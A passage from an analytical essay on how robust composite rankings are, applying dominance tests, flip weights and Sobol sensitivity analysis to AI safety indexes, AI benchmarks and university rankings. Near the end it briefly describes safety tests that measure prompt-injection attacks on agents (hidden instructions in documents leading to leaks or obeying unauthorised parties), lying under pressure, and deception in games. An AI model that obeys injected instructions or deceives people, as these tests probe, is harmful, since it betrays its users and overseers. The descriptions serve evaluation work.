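Without ethics, the two leaders are best read as level, because the scores are too coarse to show which is ahead. Each score is rounded to two decimals and can be off by up to 0.005, so the sum of the five remaining gaps can be off by up to 0.05. Qwen leads by only 0.01 on that sum. The institute prints Claude's total as 0.62, although the printed scores average 0.627. If that total comes from unrounded scores, Claude's scores are slightly lower overall than they look, which favours Qwen. This is weak evidence, because other averages in the same report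 contain errors. The order also depends on the type of mean, since a geometric mean of the five scores puts Claude ahead by 0.564 to 0.563.

Leave-one-out tests can miss a dependence when two components measure nearly the same thing. Suppose we add an exact copy of component 1 to the earlier version of the three-component index. A still leads by 60 to 59 when we remove one copy, so the test doesn't detect the dependence. Removing both copies puts B ahead by 58.5 to 42.5. The test should therefore remove heavily overlapping components together.

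### Counting leads and testing for dominance

Claude leads Qwen on four of six components, whereas A leads B on only one of three. This count is useful alongside the gap table because it distinguishes an entity that trails on almost all the other components from one that is roughly level on them. It doesn't measure the size of the leads, though, and three of Claude's four are between 0.01 and 0.03.

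If an entity scores at least as high as its rival on every component and higher on at least one, it dominates the rival, and no set of weights can put it behind. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves this and its converse. The entity's overall lead is a weighted sum of its leads on each component, so it can't be negative if none of those leads is. If the entity trails on even one component, putting all the weight on that component reverses the order. Dominance also holds under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher, so the choice between such normalisations can't put the entity behind either.

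One strong rival rarely dominates another. Among the eight models on TrustLLM, this happens in four of the 28 pairs: Claude dominates Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral, and Qwen dominates Grok. Qwen fails to dominate Mistral, which comes last, only because Mistral scores 0.51 on truthfulness and Qwen 0.50. A yes-or-no test gives this lopsided pair the same result as a close contest.

Foster and colleagues therefore also measure how near a comparison is to dominance. Let G be the leader's overall lead and M its largest deficit on any one component. Their measure is

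r = G / (G + M)

r equals 1 when the leader has no deficit. Otherwise, it is the share of the weight that a critic could move from the stated weights to any components without reversing the order. For Qwen's lead over Mistral, r is 0.105/(0.105 + 0.01), or 91 per cent. It is 37 per cent for Claude's lead over Qwen and 5 per cent for A's lead over B.

Two equal leads can differ greatly on this measure. Foster and colleagues applied it to the Human Development Index with data for 2004, when the index was still an equally weighted arithmetic mean:

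| Comparison | Overall lead | Gap on health | Gap on education | Gap on standard of living | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | +0.003 | +0.011 | +0.005 | 100% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | −0.037 | +0.020 | +0.036 | 14% |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | +0.056 | +0.010 | −0.031 | 28% |

Iceland's lead is twice as large as Australia's but much less secure. Ireland's lead is an awkward case for the leave-one-out test, because Canada moves ahead if we drop standard of living and also, narrowly, if we drop education. Ireland's place therefore depends on its strength in both components rather than on either one alone.

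Across all 177 countries, about 70 per cent of the pairs passed the dominance test, but only four of the 45 pairs in the top ten did. Most pairs in a long list are far apart, while readers tend to care about neighbours. The pass rate also depends on how closely the components' rankings agree. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, link the number of pairs that pass to Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings. With two components and no ties, the share that passes is (1 + τ)/2. If the components rank the entities identically, every pair passes, and if they are unrelated, about half do. A high pass rate may therefore mean only that the components rank the entities similarly.

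### The weight at which the order flips

The remaining check asks how far one weight would have to move before two entities change places. The usual convention is to let the other components share the rest of the weight equally. Suppose that the leader is ahead by d on one component and behind by an average of m on the others. If the component has weight w, the lead is wd − (1 − w)m, which is zero at

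w* = m / (m + d)

For Claude and Qwen, d is 0.15 and m is 0.002, so the flip weight w* is 0.002/0.152, or about 1.3 per cent. The stated weight of ethics is 16.7 per cent. It would have to fall by more than nine tenths before Qwen took the lead, even though Claude does not lead when ethics is left out.

Like C's lead over B in the earlier example, Claude's lead therefore depends on one component but is not fragile to that component's weight. An earlier TrustLLM table, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025), shows a lead that is both dependent and fragile. GLM 4, from the Chinese company now called Z.ai, shares first place with Claude 4 Opus, with both printed as 0.64, but GLM's six scores average 0.637 and Claude's average 0.632. GLM scores 0.61 on fairness, where the next best model scores 0.45, and without fairness it would rank fifth of seven.

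| Leader and rival | Lead on the decisive component | Average deficit on the others | Flip weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 35 | 16 | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| C over B | 40 | 1 | 2.4% | 33.3% |
| GLM 4 over Claude 4 Opus, 2025 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 over Qwen3.6 Max, 2026 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 1.3% | 16.7% |

All four leaders fail the leave-one-out test, but only A and GLM 4 would lose their lead after a small change in one component's weight. A critic of GLM 4's first place could argue that fairness deserves 14 per cent instead of 17, which would be hard to disprove. A critic of Claude's first place would have to argue that ethics deserves almost no weight, which is a dispute about whether the ethics test belongs in the index.

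A rank can also be fragile without depending on any one component. For example, an entity might be three points ahead of its rival on ten components and 26 behind on an eleventh. It stays ahead whichever component we leave out, but falls behind if the weight on the eleventh rises from 9.1 per cent to more than 10.3 per cent.

Rounding does not change the result for Claude. In the worst case, the true gap on ethics is 0.14 and the other five gaps add up to −0.06. The flip weight is then about 8 per cent, still less than half of the stated weight. In the best case, Claude is ahead without ethics and there is no flip weight. *TrustLLM* (2024) sets out eight principles of trustworthiness but tests only six, leaving out transparency and accountability. Even if those two had scores and equal weights, ethics would still have a weight of 12.5 per cent, although the new scores could change the order.

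A full check repeats the calculation for every component and every rival. O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues (2026), in *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model*, give an exact method for finding the range within which each weight can move without changing the ranking, and use it to compare ways of producing biogas. Analysts had previously searched for such limits by trial and error. If we ask only when Claude keeps first place on TrustLLM, and again share the remaining weight equally, the ranges are these:

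| Component | Weights that keep Claude first | Model that overtakes beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0–100% | None |
| Safety | 0–47% | Qwen3.6 Max |
| Fairness | 0–70% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Privacy | 0–76% | GPT-5.5 |
| Ethics | 1.3–100% | Qwen3.6 Max |
| Robustness | 0–53% | Qwen3.6 Max |

These ranges apply only when one weight is varied at a time. If safety and robustness both rise to 30 per cent and the other four components fall to 10 per cent each, Claude and Qwen tie, even though the weight on ethics is still far above 1.3 per cent. Varying several choices together requires other methods.

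### Anthropic's lead among the companies

The AI Safety Index ranks companies by averaging six domain grades, so the same checks apply, but only to whole domains. Within a domain, expert reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody outside the institute can remove one indicator and recompute the result.

An indicator may not carry the same weight for every company. Military use of AI is one of the nine indicators for current harms. Several companies had dropped earlier bans on military work, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. It may therefore have lowered Anthropic's grade without affecting the others'. The institute acknowledges that letting experts choose the weights is in tension with full consistency across reviewers and domains.

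The July 2026 grades for five of the nine companies were as follows:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | F | F | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C− | C− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | D− | D− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | D | D | D |
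| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The institute appears to round down, so each letter covers a range of scores, and a C+ runs from 2.3 to just under 2.7. OpenAI's overall grades fit this pattern. Its 2.31 in December 2025 earned a C+, while the institute's table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both list its 2.28 in July as a C. The institute's text calls the July grade a C+, presumably by mistake. These ranges are wide but still allow some firm conclusions.

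Anthropic's first place does not rest on one domain. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic leads in five of the six domains and OpenAI leads in risk assessment. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI totals 2.28 points across the six. Its largest lead is in governance, where its B is below 3.3 points and OpenAI's C is at least 2.0, so governance contributes at most 1.3 points. Without governance, Anthropic's average score would still be about 0.2 points or more above OpenAI's, and removing any other domain would leave it further ahead. Both companies have a C+ in risk assessment, so OpenAI's lead there is below 0.4 points. If the other five domains were weighted equally, risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first.

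Lower in the ranking, current harms accounts for most of the lead that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have over xAI. Both finish above xAI although it has better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks. Summed over the six domains, Z.ai's lead is 1.38 points and Alibaba Cloud's is 1.32. The gap between a C− (at least 1.7) and an F (below 0.7) in current harms gives each of them more than a point over xAI, or at least about 70 per cent of the lead.

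It is less clear whether xAI would overtake Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai without the current harms domain. If we convert the letter grades to numbers, xAI comes out ahead with 0.54, against 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.34 for Z.ai. But the letter grades are too coarse to rely on here, since they also put Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the wrong order. If we use the published overall scores instead, xAI would pass both companies if its unrounded current harms score was below about 0.3. If that score was higher, the answer could depend on decimals that the institute doesn't publish.

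xAI's F has little to do with its safety test results. Grok does better than Z.ai's GLM 5.1 on HELM Safety and the Risk Index, slightly worse on TrustLLM, and clearly worse only on AIR-Bench. Reviewers pointed instead to reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs, including minors. Someone who thinks such incidents should count heavily has no reason to object to xAI's rank depending on them.

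Most of xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh came from domains other than current harms, the one that separates it from its neighbours. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17 overall, even though it had an F for current harms then too. By July, the sum of its six domain scores had fallen by about 3.1 points. Current harms can account for at most 0.7 of that, because xAI's grade was in the F band both times. The larger losses were in governance, which fell from a D to an F, and information sharing, which fell from a C to a D. The editions are not perfectly comparable, since the institute added two indicators for current harms and one reviewer, but neither change affects this arithmetic.

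## Testing the whole ranking against other reasonable choices

The checks on Claude's lead over Qwen varied one thing at a time. But building an index involves several choices, and a change that seems to make little difference alone may alter the order when combined with another. Uncertainty analysis varies the choices together and measures how much the scores and ranks change. Sensitivity analysis then finds which choices cause these changes.

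### From a list of choices to a rank range

The analyst first lists the choices that informed people could dispute, with the options that somebody would defend for each:

| Choice | Typical options |
|---|---|
| Components | All of them, or all but one |
| Scaling | Min-max with various end points, z-scores, or raw scores if they share a scale |
| Weights | Equal, experts' weights, or random draws |
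| Combining rule | Arithmetic mean, geometric mean or average rank |
| Missing scores | Average what exists, impute, or drop the component |

Choosing one option from each row gives one version of the index. A spreadsheet can compute every version if there are only a few dozen. If there are too many, or if the weights can take any value, the analyst draws a few thousand versions at random. The analyst must exclude combinations that don't work, such as a geometric mean of z-scores, because many z-scores are negative.

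The analyst ranks the entities in every version of the index and reports each entity's range of ranks, its median rank, and the share of versions in which it keeps its published rank. If the versions are drawn at random, the 5th and 95th percentile ranks are more stable than the best and worst ranks, which tend to move further apart as the number of draws grows. Percentages estimated from a thousand draws are accurate to within about three percentage points.

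The Shanghai ranking of universities makes a convenient small example. *Academic Ranking of World Universities* (2008) prints six component scores for each university: prize-winning alumni, prize-winning staff, highly cited researchers, papers in *Nature* and *Science*, all indexed papers, and performance per head. The first and last have a weight of 10 per cent and the others 20. Cambridge comes fourth. Allowing either the stated weights or equal ones, and letting a critic remove any one component, gives 14 versions. Cambridge's place among the published top eight is then as follows:

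| Component removed | Stated weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4th | 2nd |
| Alumni | 5th | 6th |
| Staff prizes | 5th | 4th |
| Highly cited researchers | 2nd | 2nd |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 3rd | 2nd |
| All papers | 3rd | 2nd |
| Performance per head | 5th | Joint 2nd |

Cambridge ranks from second to sixth across the 14 versions, and it keeps its published rank in only two of them. Harvard ranks first in all 14.

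### Drawing weights at random

Analysts usually draw random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to one. In its simplest form it has one setting, α, and every component has an expected weight of 1/k. When α is 1, all possible sets of weights are equally likely. To draw such a set in a spreadsheet, take a random number u between 0 and 1 for each component, calculate −ln u, and divide each result by their total. Larger values of α keep the weights closer to equal. The standard deviation of each weight is

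√((k − 1) / (k²(kα + 1)))

To centre the draws on unequal stated weights, the analyst gives each component its own α, in proportion to its weight.

The choice of α can decide the result. The table shows how often A (95, 40, 45) and C (100, 57, 58) from the earlier examples beat B (60, 58, 59):

| α | Standard deviation of each weight | A ahead of B | C ahead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 24 points | 47% | 95% |
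| 10 | 8 points | 57% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3 points | 76% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 99% | Almost 100% |

An analyst could therefore report either that A usually loses to B or that A nearly always wins, without changing any scores. C keeps its lead under every setting. Each percentage is the share of weight sets that produce a given result under a distribution the analyst chose, not the probability that A is better than B.

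A uniform distribution includes many sets of weights that nobody would propose, even though it sounds neutral. With six components, one of them gets more than half of the total weight in about 19 per cent of draws. This is why Sha and Zhao's leaderboard changed leader much more often under uniform weights than under weights close to equal. A report that uses random weights should state how far they typically differ from the index's stated weights, since few readers can judge this from a value of α.

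### Which choice causes the movement

Let Y be the result of interest, such as one entity's rank or its lead over a rival, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices. The first-order Sobol index, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol, is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

This is the formula for the correlation ratio, but the variance is now across versions of the index instead of across entities. Sᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on choice i. The total index is

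Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Tᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst fixed every choice except i. The difference between Tᵢ and Sᵢ comes from interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. If the analyst draws the choices independently, the first-order indices (Sᵢ) add up to at most 1 and the total indices (Tᵢ) to at least 1.

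Two of the choices in the Shanghai example are enough to show how this works. Cambridge's lead over Stanford, in points, is:

| | Alumni score included | Alumni score removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | −3.3 | −9.2 |
| Equal weights | +1.3 | −8.5 |

The variance of the four leads is 18.2. The average lead is −1.0 with the alumni score and −8.9 without it, and the variance of those two averages is 15.5. The first-order index for the alumni choice is therefore 15.5/18.2, or 0.85. For the weights, the averages are −6.3 and −3.6, which gives an index of 0.10. The remaining 0.05 is interaction, because switching to equal weights helps Cambridge much more when the alumni score is included. Adding the interaction to each first-order index gives total indices of 0.90 for the alumni choice and 0.15 for the weights.

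The sensitivity indices change if Y records only who is ahead, with 1 if Cambridge leads and 0 if it doesn't. Cambridge leads only in the version with equal weights and the alumni score. Each choice now has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3, so interaction accounts for a third of the variance. The weights looked unimportant for the size of the lead, but they affect the order as much as the alumni score does. An analyst testing a claim about ranks should therefore calculate the indices for ranks.

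With many versions, analysts usually make the estimate by drawing two random sets of N versions and swapping one choice at a time between them. This takes N(k + 2) recalculations for k choices. With five choices and an N of 1,000, that is 7,000 recalculations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

### The Technology Achievement Index

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*, applied these methods to the Technology Achievement Index, the OECD handbook's running example. The handbook, which the three co-wrote, includes an analysis of the same kind for 23 countries. It varies five choices:

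- whether to leave out a component, and which one;
- whether to use min-max scaling, z-scores or raw values;
- whether to combine by a weighted mean, a geometric mean or pairwise comparisons;
- whether to set weights by budget allocation, the analytic hierarchy process or benefit of the doubt;
- which expert's weights to use.

The result of interest is the average number of places by which countries move from their original ranks.

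| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Component left out | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Scaling | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Combining rule | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Weighting method | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Choice of expert | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 0.50 | 1.60 |

The five choices acting separately explain only half of the variance. The weighting method explains 4 per cent alone but 33 per cent when its interactions with the other choices are included, so an analyst who looked only at first-order effects might have dismissed it. Part of the interaction is built into the design, since the choice of expert can't matter under benefit-of-the-doubt weighting, which doesn't use experts.

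Countries in the middle of the table moved most. The handbook concludes that makers who disagree about the combining rule are unlikely to produce a robust index, but that the ranks can be fairly stable once they settle that question. Makers can therefore use the sensitivity indices to decide which disagreement to resolve first. Here, a long debate about scaling would have made little difference to the ranks.

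### University rankings

The best-known application is to university rankings. *Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011) tested the Shanghai and *Times Higher* rankings, and *Fallacies of rankings and ratings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) describes the design. Each version included all six components or left one out. It used the original weights, equal weights, or weights from factor analysis or data envelopment analysis (the method behind benefit of the doubt). It combined the components additively, multiplicatively or by the Borda rule.

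| | Shanghai, 2008 | *Times Higher*, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities ranked | 503 | 400 |
| Published rank outside the 99% interval of simulated ranks | 54 | 250 |
| Of these, in the top 100 | 43 | 61 |
| MIT's published rank | 5th | 9th |
| MIT's simulated ranks | Top ten throughout | 4th to 35th |

A published rank outside its own interval is a more serious problem than a wide interval, because it means the official formula puts the university where hardly any other version would. This was true of nearly two thirds of the universities in the *Times Higher* ranking. MIT landed in the bracket that contains its published place, sixth to tenth, in only 13 per cent of the simulations.

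The Shanghai ranking was more stable, particularly at the top. Harvard was in the top five in every simulation and Berkeley in 97 per cent of them. Lower down, the University of California, San Francisco, was 18th in the published table but ranged from 6th to 100th in the simulations. Saisana and colleagues conclude that neither ranking supports firm statements about individual universities or countries, though comparisons between large regions, such as Europe and the United States, are more robust.

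*Higher Education Rankings* (Saisana and D'Hombres, 2008), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, pooled the twelve components of both rankings and ranked 88 leading universities in 130 different ways. The University of Pennsylvania always finished between 11th and 15th, while the University of Minnesota's results fell in at least nine different five-place brackets. For about 50 of the 88, the range was too wide to give a meaningful rank. Saisana and D'Hombres recommend publishing a bracket for each university instead of a single rank, and revising the components until most brackets are narrow enough to be useful.

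The second recommendation needs care, because makers can narrow the brackets by choosing components that repeat one another. An index of six nearly identical components would give almost the same ranking under any weights. Foster and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and redundancy. A maker who aims only for stability will end up with an index that measures very little.

### Exact answers without random draws

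If only the weights of an arithmetic mean are in dispute, sampling is unnecessary. One entity's lead over another is a weighted sum of the differences between their indicator scores. Over any region of weights with straight edges, this sum is lowest at a corner, so an entity that leads at every corner leads throughout the region.

Foster and colleagues build the region by starting from the stated weights w⁰ and moving a share r of the total weight to one component at a time. The corner for component d is

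(1 − r)w⁰ + r·e_d

where e_d puts all the weight on component d. With three equal weights and an r of 0.25, the corners are 50, 25 and 25 per cent in each of the three orders. At these corners, C leads B by 19.5, 9.25 and 9.25 points, so C stays ahead under every set of weights between them. A leads B by 9.5 points at the first corner but trails by 3.75 and 2.75 at the others. The largest r at which a lead survives is the measure from the previous section, G/(G + M), which is 5 per cent for A and 93 per cent for C.

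Seth and McGillivray instead start from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component, which may be easier for a committee to discuss. The leader's worst case gives every component its minimum weight, then adds the remaining weight to the components on which the leader is furthest behind, up to their maximums. If every weight must be between 30 and 40 per cent, A's worst case is weights of 30, 40 and 30 per cent, and it trails B by 0.9 points. With limits of 32 and 36 per cent, A still leads by 0.24 points in its worst case.

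The corner check always detects a reversal, even one in a part of the region so small that random draws can miss it. It doesn't show how large that part is, so the two methods are useful together. The corner check also works for a geometric mean if the analyst replaces each score with its logarithm. The analyst can therefore repeat it for every combination of components, scaling and combining rule without random sampling.

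### Four recent checks on AI rankings

Developers of AI benchmarks have begun to publish checks of this kind, mostly on the weights. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), seven models ran a simulated online clothes shop. The score gives 70 per cent of the weight to business results, 20 to reliability towards customers and 10 to continuity, meaning whether the model kept attending to the shop. The paper also reports rankings under two alternatives, 50/40/10 and business results alone. The only change was that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped fifth and sixth place under 50/40/10.

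Checking for dominance gives a stronger result than the three weightings because it covers every possible set of weights. All seven models score 1.000 on continuity, so it can't affect their order. In 20 of the 21 pairs, one model dominates the other, meaning that it has the higher average score on both reliability and business results, so no weights could reverse their order. The exception is Gemini and GPT, which swap when reliability has more than about 34 per cent of the weight that it shares with business results. The ranking is therefore very robust to weights, but mainly because the two components put nearly every pair in the same order.

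Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, tested four models on ten psychology experiments in a web browser. They scored completion, accuracy, and whether the data showed patterns typical of people, with weights of 15, 35 and 50 per cent. Three other sets of weights left the order unchanged, including one that counted only the human-like patterns. The treatment of incomplete sessions mattered more:

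| Model | Average over all 100 sessions | Average over measurable sessions | Measurable sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 |

A session is measurable if it produced enough data to test at least half of the patterns, by weight, and no test failed to run. Counting only measurable sessions raises Qwen from fourth to third, and also giving all the weight to the human-like patterns raises it to second. That change in weights does not raise Qwen's rank when all sessions count, so a check on the weights alone would have missed this interaction. Someone choosing a model to carry out experiments should count the abandoned sessions, but a psychologist studying how the model behaves may reasonably leave them out.

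The third check concerns a test of whether models switch between reporting experts' opinions and stating their own when asked. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) ranked eight models and recalculated the ranking under nine other scoring rules. Every rule that combined the measures kept the same four models at the top, with DeepSeek-V3.2 first. Under these rules, Kendall's τ with the published ranking was at least 0.86, which means that at most two of the 28 pairs of models swapped order. But when the models were ranked only on the measure with the largest weight, the top three finished in reverse order, with Gemma-3-27B first, and Liu and Ren decline to name a winner.

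The remaining study changed something that most makers of safety tests never list as a choice. In HarmBench, a language model judges whether each answer is harmful, and somebody has to write its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions with the same definition of harm and gave them all to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge assessed six models' answers to 400 requests. The rankings had a mean τ of 0.89 with one another, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.80 to 0.96. The printed rates give these ranges, with the safest model first:

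| Model | Answers judged harmful | Place |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0–4.2% | 1st, once jointly |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2–5.2% | Joint 1st to 2nd |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9–17.7% | Joint 2nd to 4th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8–21.9% | 3rd to 5th |
| GLM-5 | 7.9–26.6% | 4th to 5th |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3–37.5% | 6th |

DeepSeek ranks last under every wording, although its rate almost triples depending on which is used. The order at the top and bottom is stable, but the scores vary, which matters to anyone who wants to set a pass mark. Most of the sensitivity comes from requests for copyrighted text, where the share judged harmful varies by 39.6 percentage points across all six models together. It varies by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. A clearer definition of a copyright violation might therefore remove much of the problem. When Zhang also varied the judge model, the mean τ fell to 0.74,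 although that design doesn't fully separate the effects of the judge and the wording.

### Disagreement over choices and noise in the scores

A rank can also be unreliable because the scores contain chance error. A model that answered a different 400 requests, or the same ones on another day, would get a slightly different score. More data reduces this noise, but disagreement about weights would remain even if every score were perfect. To measure the noise, the analyst keeps the method fixed and resamples the data, usually with the bootstrap. This technique repeatedly draws a new set of requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores each time.

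Zhang's results mix the effect of the judge's instructions with the effect of sampling the requests. For each pair of models, the study reports the percentage of bootstrap samples in which the order depends on the instructions. The figure is 84 per cent for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 52 per cent for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2. On the full set of requests, only the first of these pairs changes order with the wording. MiniMax M2 is ahead of GPT-4.1 under 11 versions of the instructions and level under the other. Their order reverses only after resampling, so a longer test could well remove the reversals.

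The order of Liu and Ren's top three is uncertain because the bootstrap intervals around their scores (0.805, 0.782 and 0.781) overlap heavily, and because the order depends on the scoring rule. In CogArena, Gemini came first in all 2,000 bootstrap samples, so its lead is robust to sampling noise as well as to the choice of weights.

Noise alone can make the exact positions in a long ranking meaningless. In *Nondeterministic ranking of university departments*, Bonaccorsi (2016) used data from Italy's national research assessment to test which differences between departments could be distinguished from chance. The departments fell into three to seven groups, usually four to six. To compare the effect of noise with that of the method choices, an analyst can treat the bootstrap sample as one more choice and calculate its Sobol index alongside the others. If noise has the largest index, the ranking's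 makers should collect more data before they argue about the method.

### How wide a set of choices is fair

Critics of these methods argue that an analyst can make any ranking look fragile by allowing enough alternatives. They are right in the extreme case where every possible set of weights counts as reasonable, because then the order of two items is secure only if one dominates the other. Almost any close ranking would fail this test, so we learn little about an index when it fails.

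Some of the alternatives in the university studies are open to this objection. Staff per student is the *Times Higher* ranking's main measure of teaching, so a version without it arguably measures something else. A university's fall in that version doesn't show that its rank for teaching and research together is unreliable. Analysts should separate versions that measure the same thing differently from versions that change what the index measures.

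But the university results also show that a ranking can still do fairly well on a demanding test. Under the same set of alternatives, 11 per cent of universities in the Shanghai ranking fell outside their intervals, compared with 63 per cent in the other ranking. Whether or not the alternatives are all reasonable, the second ranking depends far more on its particular formula.

The best protection is to fix the options before seeing the results and give a reason for each one. It also helps to report how much change a rank can withstand, as Foster and colleagues' measure does, because readers who disagree about what is reasonable can then apply their own limits.

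Testing too narrow a set of choices misleads in the opposite direction, and makers who test their own index have a motive to do it. In StoreBench's headline comparison, for example, human experts averaged 0.708 and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.700. With continuity kept at 10 per cent, the experts stay ahead only while reliability has more than about 13 per cent of the weight, and they fall behind when only business results count. Raghuvanshi and colleagues left the experts out of their table of alternative weights. They also report that three of the 33 human results replaced earlier attempts, two after coaching and one after a platform fault. Counting the earliest completed attempts would lower the human average to 0.656, below both DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8. Counting the attempt affected by the fault would be unfair to the experts, but the models had no coached retries.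 The order of the seven models is very secure, but the claim that people beat them all depends on choices that the published check didn't vary.

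## A full check of an AI safety index: eight models on six tests

The Risk Index is small enough to go through every check. The Center for AI Safety runs all six tests itself, and a lower score is safer on each. The Future of Life Institute copied the scores of eight models on 15 May 2026. Neither organisation did the calculations below, which start from the printed scores and can be repeated in a spreadsheet.

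### What the six tests measure

Agent Red Teaming tests whether attackers can make a model acting as an agent leak confidential information, pursue a conflicting objective, or obey someone who has no authority over it. An attacker might, for example, hide instructions in a document. The score rises as more attacks succeed.

The virology score uses questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that experts judged a model should refuse. The questions ask for help with laboratory problems, and that help could be useful to a legitimate researcher or to someone making a weapon. Two models score exactly 100. Neither is likely to have answered every expert question correctly, so the score presumably counts the questions a model did not refuse, whether or not its answers were right.

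The miscalibration score compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right on the 2,500 academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. A model with 90 per cent confidence and 20 per cent accuracy has a gap of 70 points.

MASK measures whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe, so an honest mistake does not count as a lie. Machiavelli places the model in 30 text-based games, and the index uses the benchmark's measurements of deception. TextQuests Harm also uses text-based games and records wantonly harmful actions.

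The institute argues that models do not automatically do better on these six tests as they grow, so the index should be hard to "safetywash". Miscalibration is a doubtful case, because a model can improve its score just by becoming more accurate. If a model always claims 90 per cent confidence, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy falls from 70 points to 45 when its accuracy rises from 20 per cent to 45. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 newsletter, *AISN #77*, gives accuracies close to that higher figure, with 45.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

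### The scores

| Model | Agent Red Teaming | Virology refusal | Miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests Harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
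| Qwen3.6 Max | – | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

Qwen's average covers only five tests, so the remaining calculations leave it out. For the other seven models, the plain mean of the six scores matches the published average to one decimal place.

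The best score had not improved in the previous half year. When the center launched the index in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 33.6, slightly better (lower) than its successor's 34.8. This comparison assumes the center ran the tests the same way both times.

### Which tests move the ranking

Each test has a stated weight of 16.7 per cent, but the covariance shares are far from equal:

| Test | Range of scores | Covariance share | Share without Mistral | Correlation with the index |
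|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology refusal | 42.3–100.0 | 30% | 37% | 0.78 |
| Agent Red Teaming | 41.5–90.9 | 23% | 27% | 0.76 |
| Miscalibration | 28.1–80.5 | 22% | 18% | 0.95 |
| MASK | 9.9–58.6 | 19% | 15% | 0.67 |
| Machiavelli | 52.0–66.1 | 4% | 1% | 0.66 |
| TextQuests Harm | 3.9–26.2 | 1% | 2% | 0.13 |

Virology refusal has nearly twice the influence its stated weight implies, and more than twice if Mistral is left out. Machiavelli and TextQuests together have a third of the stated weight but less than 6 per cent of the influence, so the Risk Index ranks these models mostly on the other four tests.

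Machiavelli and TextQuests have small shares for different reasons. On Machiavelli, six of the seven models score between 52.0 and 56.6, so the test hardly separates them. TextQuests separates Grok, at 3.9, from the other models, which all score at least 18.8, but the order of the models on it is only weakly related to their order on the other tests. By the European Commission guide's rule of thumb, TextQuests is under-represented and no test is dominant, though miscalibration, at 0.947, is just below the threshold for dominance. All these correlations are rough because there are only seven models.

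An outlier like Grok's TextQuests score is worth checking against the data. A model that makes little progress in an adventure game may have fewer chances to do harm, for instance, so a low score could reflect poor play. The explanation does not affect Grok's published rank, because if its TextQuests score were 21.95, the average of the other six models, its index would rise to 50.1 and it would still be third.

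### Claude's lead over GPT-5.5

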